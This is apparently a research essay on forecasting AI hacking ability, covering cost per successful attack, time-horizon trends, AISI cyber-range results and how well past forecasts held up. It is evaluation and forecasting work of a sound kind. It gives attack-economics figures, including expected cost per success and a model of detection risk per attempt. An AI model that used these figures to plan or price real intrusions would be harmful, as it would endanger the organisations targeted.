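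Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how much a small budget could improve the score of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from 2024. The model initially solved 58% of 36 puzzles from a high-school competition on a single attempt. With at most eight hours on one high-end chip, costing under $36, they raised its score to over 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure and try again.

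Repeated attempts only help an attacker if the target allows retries. An attacker can study a copy of a program indefinitely, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Against that kind of target, the success rate on a single attempt matters most, and a score that counts the best of 30 attempts would overstate the danger. The case for limiting attempts in testing is therefore stronger than the case for limiting tokens.

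Cost becomes a constraint on longer attacks. AISI estimates that a task that takes a human weeks could require billions of tokens, and each billion costs about $850 at the Opus price. But prices fall, and *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that expensive tests preview abilities that will soon be much cheaper to use. A low budget is appropriate for estimating what a poorly funded attacker can do today, but forecasting next year's risk requires results from larger budgets.

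### Reporting the cost of a success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If each run costs c on average and succeeds with probability q, this is c/q. Irregular gives two results for a leading model:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
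|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Even with a 1.7% success rate, the encryption task has an expected cost of $224 per success, which many criminals can afford. The network task has a higher success rate but costs more than four times as much per success. These costs are averages. If attempts are independent, an attacker who spends $224 on the encryption task has about a 63% chance of succeeding, and needs about $670 for a 95% chance.

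The testers' cutoff also affects the cost per success. On the network task, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while failed ones often continued to the 1,000-step limit. If the testers had stopped all runs at $10, and every success had come by then, the cost per success would have been about $240 instead of $965. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls as the budget rises, because more runs succeed, and then rises as runs that won't succeed use up tokens. They recommend looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest.

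If no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, so Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before giving up. Suppose 100 independent attempts at $4 each all fail. The true success rate could still be almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so a success could cost as little as about $135 on average. A score of zero after $400 of testing is therefore weak evidence that an attack is unaffordable.

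The cost of a successful attack remains informative after a test is saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Its success rate there can't rise any further, but the cost of each success can still fall. METR's 2026 review of ways to measure ability notes that comparing an AI agent's cost with a human's also remains useful when the agent is better at every level of spending. A forecaster could predict when an attack on a given range will cost less than $100, though testers would need to publish token counts alongside prices so that others could tell whether the model had improved or the price per token had dropped.

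## Trends in hacking scores, and the models that broke them

Forecasters usually predict when AI systems will reach a given level of hacking ability by plotting the best models' results against their release dates and extending the line. Time horizons suit this better than ordinary benchmark scores because they have no upper limit and can combine tasks from several benchmarks in one curve. In 2025 and early 2026, several researchers used them to estimate how fast hacking ability was growing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and both models did much better than the trends implied.

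### How a time horizon is computed

METR developed the method for software tasks. Testers first establish how long each task takes a human expert, either by timing experts or by asking them for estimates. They then run a model on all the tasks and fit an S-shaped curve that relates its probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50% horizon. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Testers choose the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

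A horizon means little unless the success rate is given with it, because the same model has very different horizons at different rates. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7, it should complete about 20% of four-hour tasks. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. Dividing that by β gives about two halvings of task length, so the model's 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. Its 99% horizon is under 40 seconds.

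To find the trend, testers take the best models of each period, plot the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. A straight line here means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, D, in months. If the trend continues, a horizon of H₀ today will grow to H in D·log₂(H/H₀) months.

A horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and an AI agent may need more time than that or much less. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, points out that a horizon isn't the time an agent can work unattended. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet they easily complete others that people find hard.

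### Doubling times up to early 2026

Peters (2025) made an early estimate for hacking in a personal research project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Peters used five benchmarks, with tasks that take a human expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. Horizons were doubling about every 5 months.

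Peters listed the project's weaknesses that November in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Each model had only one attempt per task, AI helped estimate the human times, and all the long tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles. In an online discussion, Peters also agreed that using the fastest team's solving time as the human time could have made the horizons too short. If a typical professional needs an hour for a puzzle that the fastest team solves in ten minutes, a model that solves it gets credit for only a ten-minute task.

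AISI uses its own tasks, which test skills such as taking apart compiled software and attacking websites. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months at both the 50% and 80% success rates. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

The revision, based on three months of new evidence, made a large difference to any forecast. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A horizon of 8 hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings, which would take about 39 months at the original rate and 23 at the revised one. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, the revision moves the date from the end of 2028 to August 2027, 16 months earlier.

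In 2026, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research published a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. It rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens per task. Those two models were already above both fitted trend lines, according to Clark's *import ai 452*.

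The researchers also reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with ten million tokens, and its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. They took this as a sign they were still underestimating progress.

The increase is hard to interpret, though. A model that retries the tasks it failed will solve some of them even with the same budget. If it had a 50% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, retrying the failures would raise its score to 75%. The 10.5-hour figure also depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data, because the longest task in the study was 6.8 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the work.

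The summary also shows that the type of task varies with length. The shortest tasks, which take a person seconds or minutes, require only one or a few commands. Tasks that take half an hour to seven hours are mostly competition puzzles or exercises with real software flaws. A model that improves only at the puzzles will appear to have a longer horizon, even if it is no better at keeping a long piece of work on track.

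The estimates imply very different waits for the same 30-fold increase:

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Months from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 25 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 39 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 23 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 48 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 28 |

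Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting date. The three estimates that put most weight on recent models range from 4.7 to 5.7 months, even though they come from different sets of tasks.

The studies agree much less on the horizons themselves. If the best models could manage 6-minute tasks in June 2025, as Peters found, a 5-month doubling time would have brought them to about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus measured about three hours for models released that month, ten times as much. Different testing budgets and different estimates of how long the tasks take humans could account for most of this gap. A forecaster can therefore have some confidence in a doubling time, but very little in a claim that models can now do "three-hour" hacking tasks. Forecasters also shouldn't combine the starting point from one study with the growth rate from another.

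### Two models above the line

Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six. AISI concluded that the two models had substantially exceeded both of its trends.

Seven months separate Sonnet 4.5 from Mythos Preview. Over that time, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes should have grown to about 29 minutes on the November trend and 45 minutes on the February trend. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it came out, in which case this comparison exaggerates the jump. But even if the starting horizon were four times as long, it would have grown to only three hours on the February trend.

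AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on individual models. Leaving out any one of them changed the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which meant reaching an 8-hour horizon in 20 to 25 months. That narrow range turned out to be far too late. The check can show whether one unusual model is distorting the past trend, but not whether future models will follow it. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives a similar warning about its own projections of METR's data. It refits the trend 10,000 times with different selections of models, and notes that the resulting ranges leave out uncertainty about the tasks.

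Software engineering showed much less of a break. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. This is weak evidence that the jump was larger in hacking than in programming generally, because one model can't change a fitted line very much.

### How the gap between the two models stayed hidden

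Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, using a version of the method behind its general capability index. From early 2025, the best models' scores on the hacking index had risen in a roughly straight line. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

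"Months ahead" means the distance between a model's score and the line, divided by the line's monthly rise. Both quantities are uncertain, so the intervals are wide. The two models' intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, but this overlap makes the difference between the models look less certain than it is. For example, if Epoch AI has drawn the line too low, both models will appear too far ahead, but their order won't change.

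Many people had nevertheless thought the two models were about equal, partly because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy that Anthropic saved before it finished training the model. That checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April was much stronger.

The difference was also hard to see on saturated tests. If one model's log-odds of success are one unit higher than another's on every test, the stronger model scores 62% on a test where the weaker one scores 38%. On a test where the weaker model scores 98%, the stronger one scores just over 99%, a difference of half a task if the test has 40 tasks. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, and its lead became visible on harder tests, especially ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench.

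AISI's results for the stronger version fit this explanation, though they are noisy. On "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. On the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had succeeded. Epoch AI couldn't include that result in its index because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed. Epoch AI also left out an analysis in which Anthropic found large gains in exploit development, so the index may slightly understate Mythos Preview's lead.

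Fitting a trend requires one date and one score per model, but a model can change a great deal between its first test and its release. A forecaster who had plotted the early checkpoint would have concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were level, and might have missed the largest departure from the trend.

The index also isn't fully independent of the time-horizon studies. It includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, along with two sets of results that Lyptus produced for its own study. When the index and AISI's horizons both show a jump, that is partly because they share data. Many of the index's other scores come from the companies that built the models.

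A 7-month lead also does not establish that hacking ability rose more than general ability. On Anthropic's version of the general index, Mythos Preview was about 5 months ahead of the trend line for earlier Claude models, and 5 months is within the hacking lead's interval of 3 to 13 months. The two leads are measured against different trend lines, but they are compatible with one broad advance that improved hacking along with other abilities.

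### How firm the evidence is

AISI's long horizons depend on those six tasks of eight hours or more. If they are a fair sample of long hacking tasks, a model that could solve 80% of such tasks would solve all six about a quarter of the time, and a model that could solve only 60% would do so about 5% of the time. Solving all six is therefore not enough to establish an 80% horizon of eight hours for long hacking tasks in general. Six different tasks might also have been much harder or easier for AI.

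Near-perfect scores also make a model's time horizon hard to estimate. Locating the 80% point on the fitted curve requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. If it almost never fails, horizons of 15 hours and 150 hours may fit the results almost equally well. AISI gives the two models very wide upper error bars for this reason.

Some researchers leave such models out. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows a rule from METR's work and omits any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This avoids relying on estimates the tasks can't support, but it also removes the models most likely to show that progress has sped up. If the true trend is steepening, a line fitted to the remaining models will be too shallow.

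Human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. An error that affects every task equally does little harm to the trend, because doubling all the times would double every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. Errors that grow with task length are worse. If the times for short tasks are right but an "8-hour" task really takes 4 hours, progress from 16 minutes to that task is 3.9 doublings instead of 4.9, and an apparent doubling time of 4.7 months is really 5.9 months.

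Each trend also depends on few models, because only the best of each period count. With so few points, it is hard to tell a permanent change of pace from one unusually good model. AISI said at the time that it didn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

None of these weaknesses accounts for the jump. Errors in the human times affect old and new models alike, and a lucky choice of six tasks wouldn't explain the results on ExploitGym or ExploitBench. The weaknesses do make the size of the jump very uncertain. Two models clearly beat the trend, but AISI's tasks were too short to measure by how much, and Epoch AI could only estimate that the better model was between 3 and 13 months ahead.

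### From June to December 2026

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, was released in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview, and was only modestly better at hacking. On CyScenarioBench it scored 36.7%, up from 29.2%. In an Anthropic test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, it crashed the target 80% of the time, up from 76.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was well behind both models, with 16.6% and 61.5% on the two tests. Even a fast trend would have produced roughly this modest a gain in two months, so the result doesn't show that the earlier jump was a one-off.

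By then AISI needed harder tests. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many standard defence recommendations. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody planted one in Zero Energy, so a model has to find its own way in.

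OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

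The jump from no successes to a perfect record may overstate the improvement, because these figures count only complete attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol may have got most of the way through the network. The results also leave out GPT-6 Astra's unfinished runs. If the model was struggling in those, its true success rate is below 100%. With 11 successes in 11 runs, a true rate as low as 76% is still plausible.

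Success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but their costs differ greatly. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models were released less than three months apart, but two models are too few to establish a trend in cost.

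AISI described the results as a rapid advance since April 2026, when it first reported that a model had completed "The Last Ones", a network with much weaker defences. The NCSC made a stronger claim in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Results for other companies' models are less complete. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Fable 5 had scored 162.5 about five months earlier. At the long-run rate of 16.6 points a year, that gain of 11.5 points would take about eight months. General ability therefore seems to have grown faster than usual during 2026. This makes a return to the old pace in hacking less likely, though the evidence is only indirect. There is less evidence about Google's models.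 The Zero Energy results that AISI published on 1 December covered only OpenAI's models, so they can't show whether the newest Gemini models have improved as quickly. AISI said it expected to test other companies' models later.

On balance, the faster pace appears to have continued, at least for OpenAI's best models. A doubling time of 8 months is very hard to reconcile with the results since April, but it is much less clear what should replace it. AISI reported completed attacks on Zero Energy, not a time horizon, so the results can't be converted into a new doubling time. The known results would also fit a series of sudden jumps with slower periods in between. Drawing a smooth, steeper line through them would mean assuming a regularity that nobody has measured.

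The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones has been steadier. Lyptus put it at 5.7 months in early 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. AISI estimated 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made Kimi K3.1 Pro available for download in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

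The delay is easier to estimate than a horizon because both models take the same test, so any error in the human times affects both. It also gives a more useful forecast, since forecasters have already seen the ability and only need to predict when it will spread. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so a delay of 4 to 7 months means an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. That range assumes that developers of open models can match a sudden jump as quickly as they matched earlier, more gradual progress.

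## Dated forecasts compared with the outcomes

Several early-2025 forecasts of hacking scores can now be checked against the outcomes. They are better evidence of how well scores can be forecast than a curve fitted to past scores, because the forecasters published a number and a date in advance and could have been wrong. Someone who fits a curve afterwards can choose the starting date, the models and the shape of the curve after seeing the results, and most records of progress look regular under some combination of those choices.

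Hindsight also makes results seem more predictable than they were. When Claude Opus 4.6 got a nearly perfect score on Cybench in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this "was expected with the trajectory of model performance". Three months earlier, in the system card published with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had said only that it expected improvements to continue, which would have fitted almost any later score.

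### A forecast from February 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted the best model's scores in each period on Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They focused on the best models because new risks are most likely to appear there first.

They began by testing six methods on 38 open models and six general benchmarks. Each method used either a model's release date or its training compute. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the principal component described earlier or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. As in chess, a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of comparisons.

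To imitate real forecasting, the researchers sorted the models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points (root mean square):

| Starting point | Straight to score | Via chat rating | Via principal component |
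|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods and a slightly worse one in the direct method. Date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms, which compute doesn't measure. But it is a good predictor only for leading models. Across all the models, date was the worst of the four predictors the team compared, with an error of 14.6 points, presumably because companies keep releasing small, weak models alongside their best ones.

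The path through the principal component was the most accurate, but it requires every model to have scores on the same benchmarks. Companies had also stopped publishing their training compute. Pimpale and colleagues therefore chose the path from date to chat rating to score, which has two steps:

rating = a·date + b

ln(score/(1 − score)) = c·rating + d

They fitted the first line to the leading models only and the second to all the models. Substituting the first into the second makes the log-odds of success a straight line in time, so the forecast has the same S-shape as the direct method's. The advantage of using ratings is that the second line can be fitted to data from every model, rather than only the handful that are ever in the lead.

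The team then ran 17 models on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified in a simple set-up with a command line, Python, a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this set-up, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Because of this gap, the team published two forecasts for each benchmark. The low-elicitation forecast used only the team's own runs, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best published results.

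The two forecasts reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 and January 2028, almost two years apart. On Cybench, the dates were December 2026 and June 2027, only six months apart. The team thought this gap was small because few people had yet tried hard to score well on Cybench.

### Predictions and results

The high-elicitation forecasts are the fairer ones to compare with published records, since developers use their own tools and tune them:

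| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench score, January 2026 | 66% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Cybench reaches 90% | December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, 93%) |
| SWE-bench Verified score, January 2026 | 87% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | By 7 April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9%) |

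The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, which makes it a poor prediction of the score but not an absurd one. The same method was typically off by 9.5 points when tested on past data, but some of those tests predicted scores only two months ahead, and this forecast was made eleven months ahead.

The forecast was much less accurate about the date. Rising from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December requires a gain of about 0.14 a month in log-odds. At that pace, models would have reached 82% in July, but Opus 4.5 did so about seven months earlier. Models passed 90% ten months before the central forecast and two months before the start of the 95% interval.

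Opus 4.5's 82% is its average success rate on a single attempt, so retries didn't inflate it. Anthropic gave the model a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools. But the company ran only 39 of the 40 tasks for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Opus 4.6, citing technical problems and lack of time. If Opus 4.6 had failed all three missing tasks, it would have scored 86% on the full set, short of 90%. The forecast would still have been too slow, because its curve doesn't reach 86% until about September 2026.

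The choice of tasks can also change a model's score a lot. Opus 4.5 scored 82% on 39 tasks and 79% when Anthropic later reported its score on 37. The Mythos Preview system card gave Opus 4.5 a score of 89% on 35 tasks, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of that document. Changes to the test set-up may explain some of the difference.

Checking the forecast against the public Cybench leaderboard, which Zhang and colleagues maintain, would have led to the opposite conclusion. A copy of the leaderboard in TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense* still had Claude Sonnet 4.5 in first place in April 2026, with 55%, and nobody had added a result for six months. By that record, the low-elicitation forecast of 55% was exactly right and the high-elicitation forecast was 11 points too high. A forecast therefore has to name both the test and the source of the scores it will be checked against.

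On SWE-bench Verified, the errors were in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February. Then Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to figures collected in a Hacker News discussion, *System Card* (be7a, 2026). The forecast date for 90% was off by about a month at most, but scores stayed flat over the winter and then rose 13 points at once, rather than following the smooth curve.

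The low-elicitation forecast of 54% for SWE-bench Verified is harder to grade because someone would have to run newer models with the original tools and limits. A leaderboard chart on Simon Willison's weblog lists Opus 4.5 at 76.8%. If the testers used a similarly simple set-up, the forecast was more than 20 points too low, and newer models need much less help from special tools than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

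### What other forecasters expected

At about the same time, AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, surveyed people on what several scores would be at the end of 2025, including the score on Cybench. Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the questions were meant to track something close to the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. This focus probably attracted people who expected fast progress.

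Cybench scores rose faster than the respondents' combined forecast, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which was too high.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users the same questions, with similar results. Early in 2025, eight forecasters in the site's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected a best Cybench score of 70.3%, about 12 points too low. Twelve expected 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified, about 8 points too high. The latest estimate on a separate question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, is 82.6%, almost exactly right. But users can revise their forecasts as results come out, so that estimate may partly reflect scores they had already seen.

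For other abilities, the accuracy of forecasts has depended heavily on who made them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

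Todd's own forecasts from August 2025 were higher than most people's. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but the best score was 53% by the end of 2025. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the ranges Todd had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. These examples concern mathematics, programming and business, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking.

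*AI 2027* itself, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

### Which way the errors lean

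Forecasters consistently underestimated AI performance on Cybench, even in a survey where they overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. The underestimates have several possible explanations, most of which can be roughly tested against the record.

Reasoning models are the most obvious possible explanation for why the forecasts were too low. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their forecasts to models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and they warned that a shift to reasoning models could make the forecasts too low. According to Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), some of the team already thought the forecasts were too low when they were published.

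OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the AI Digest survey was open, so forecasts made before and after the announcement can be compared. Kokotajlo finished 41st of 413 forecasters overall and 8th of the 138 who had answered before the announcement, so the top 41 included 8 of those 138 (6%) and 33 of the 275 who answered later (12%). Knowing about o3 seems to have helped, although the later group also had more time to think. Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, since they should have pushed SWE-bench Verified scores above the forecasts too.

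Most of the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 must have come from the model rather than from better elicitation. Sonnet 4.5 scored only five points higher in Anthropic's own tests (60%) than on the public leaderboard (55%). Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 82% in the same Anthropic tests. In log-odds, the rise from 60% to 82% equals about eight months of progress at the pace Pimpale and colleagues had forecast.

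Companies had also begun to train models for security work. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team improved Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and repair flaws, while avoiding skills that clearly favour attackers. With ten attempts per task, the model solved 76.5% of 37 Cybench tasks, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7 seven months earlier. It did better with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten. The company didn't publish a version of Sonnet 4.5 without the extra training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from that training.

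A forecast based on chat ratings would tend to miss such training, because the ratings come from people comparing two answers, and few of them ask the models to break into something. The original data already contained a hint of this. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same rating (1285 and 1284), but GPT-4o solved 5 of the 40 Cybench tasks and Claude solved 8.

Those 8 tasks were also the best result in the team's own runs. For the low-elicitation forecast, the team therefore had to estimate the whole S-curve from its bottom fifth, where solving one more or one fewer task changes the slope a lot.

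People who forecast by judgement have a related problem when scores are low. Todd admits to underrating the importance of a rise from 2% to 4%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will expect the next scores to be 6%, 8% and 10%, but equal steps in log-odds give about 8%, 15% and 26%.

Near the top of a benchmark's scale, the same habit makes forecasts too high instead, because each step adds fewer points and flawed tasks can hold scores down, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. This fits the record fairly well. Forecasts were too low on Cybench, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores still had most of their rise ahead, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the best systems were already past 60%. But that is only four benchmarks, and the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified all missed for much the same reasons, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

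Caution about recent trends also made forecasts too low. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. AISI faced a similar choice when it estimated how long hacking time horizons took to double, and within three months it shortened its estimate from 8 months to 4.7.

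Even forecasters who know about this problem can repeat it. In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning it could complete software tasks of that length half the time. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster progress and forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then take only one more doubling in the remaining ten months, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

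Saturation also makes that result hard to use for grading forecasts. METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the model's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would make it barely better than its predecessor, while the high end would put it past Cotra's 80th percentile. Hacking tests are saturating too, as OpenAI's best models have succeeded in every finished run on AISI's hardest range.

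The intervals Pimpale and colleagues stated were wrong. They calculated them by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamplings of the same data, which can't account for a change in how companies train models. Their interval for 90% on Cybench ran from 8 months before the forecast date to 28 months after it. The error matters for safety because the model came early, while a developer who relied on the interval would have prepared mainly for delay.

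### From a score to an ability

Anyone who had predicted in early 2025 that a model would pass 90% on Cybench in February 2026 would have been right about the score but still would not have known what the model could do to a real network. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered Cybench saturated but reported that the model failed at many of the hardest tasks in its other security tests. It also produced very few working exploits on ExploitGym.

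Anthropic also could not have used the forecast to decide when to act, because its safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking. The company had not set one because it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or kill thousands of people. It relied instead on continuing assessment, and strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4.6 based on its tests and evidence of real misuse.

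The delay between AI doing well on a test and having the real ability can also be shorter than forecasters expect. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. But Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the same month models reached 94% on FrontierMath, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas, and partly for that reason had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

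Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about two months after models saturated the hacking benchmark Cybench. Anthropic restricted access to it because of its exploit skills. Both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public, scored 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks in Mythos Preview's system card.

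## Hacking tests compared with real attacks

Cybench scores couldn't have helped Anthropic decide which of these two models to restrict. To judge what a model could do to a real organisation, testers have to include the parts of an attack that a puzzle leaves out.

### What a puzzle leaves out

The designer of a capture-the-flag puzzle does some of the attacker's work by giving the model a target that is certain to have a weakness. Finding the flag also confirms that the attack worked. A real attacker has to choose a target, then search through machines, files and accounts, most of which are no use.

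Most puzzles also have no defenders. A model that makes a mistake in an undefended test loses some tokens and tries again, but on a monitored network each attempt may alert someone who shuts the attacker out. Let q be the chance that one try at a step succeeds, and d the chance that a try gets the attacker removed. If the model keeps trying until it succeeds or someone removes it, it completes the step with probability

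q(1 − d) / (q + d − qd).

Raising this to the 32nd power gives the chance of completing a 32-step attack. With invented values of d, two models compare like this:

| Chance of removal per try | Model that succeeds on 50% of tries | Model that succeeds on 90% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 53% | 70% |
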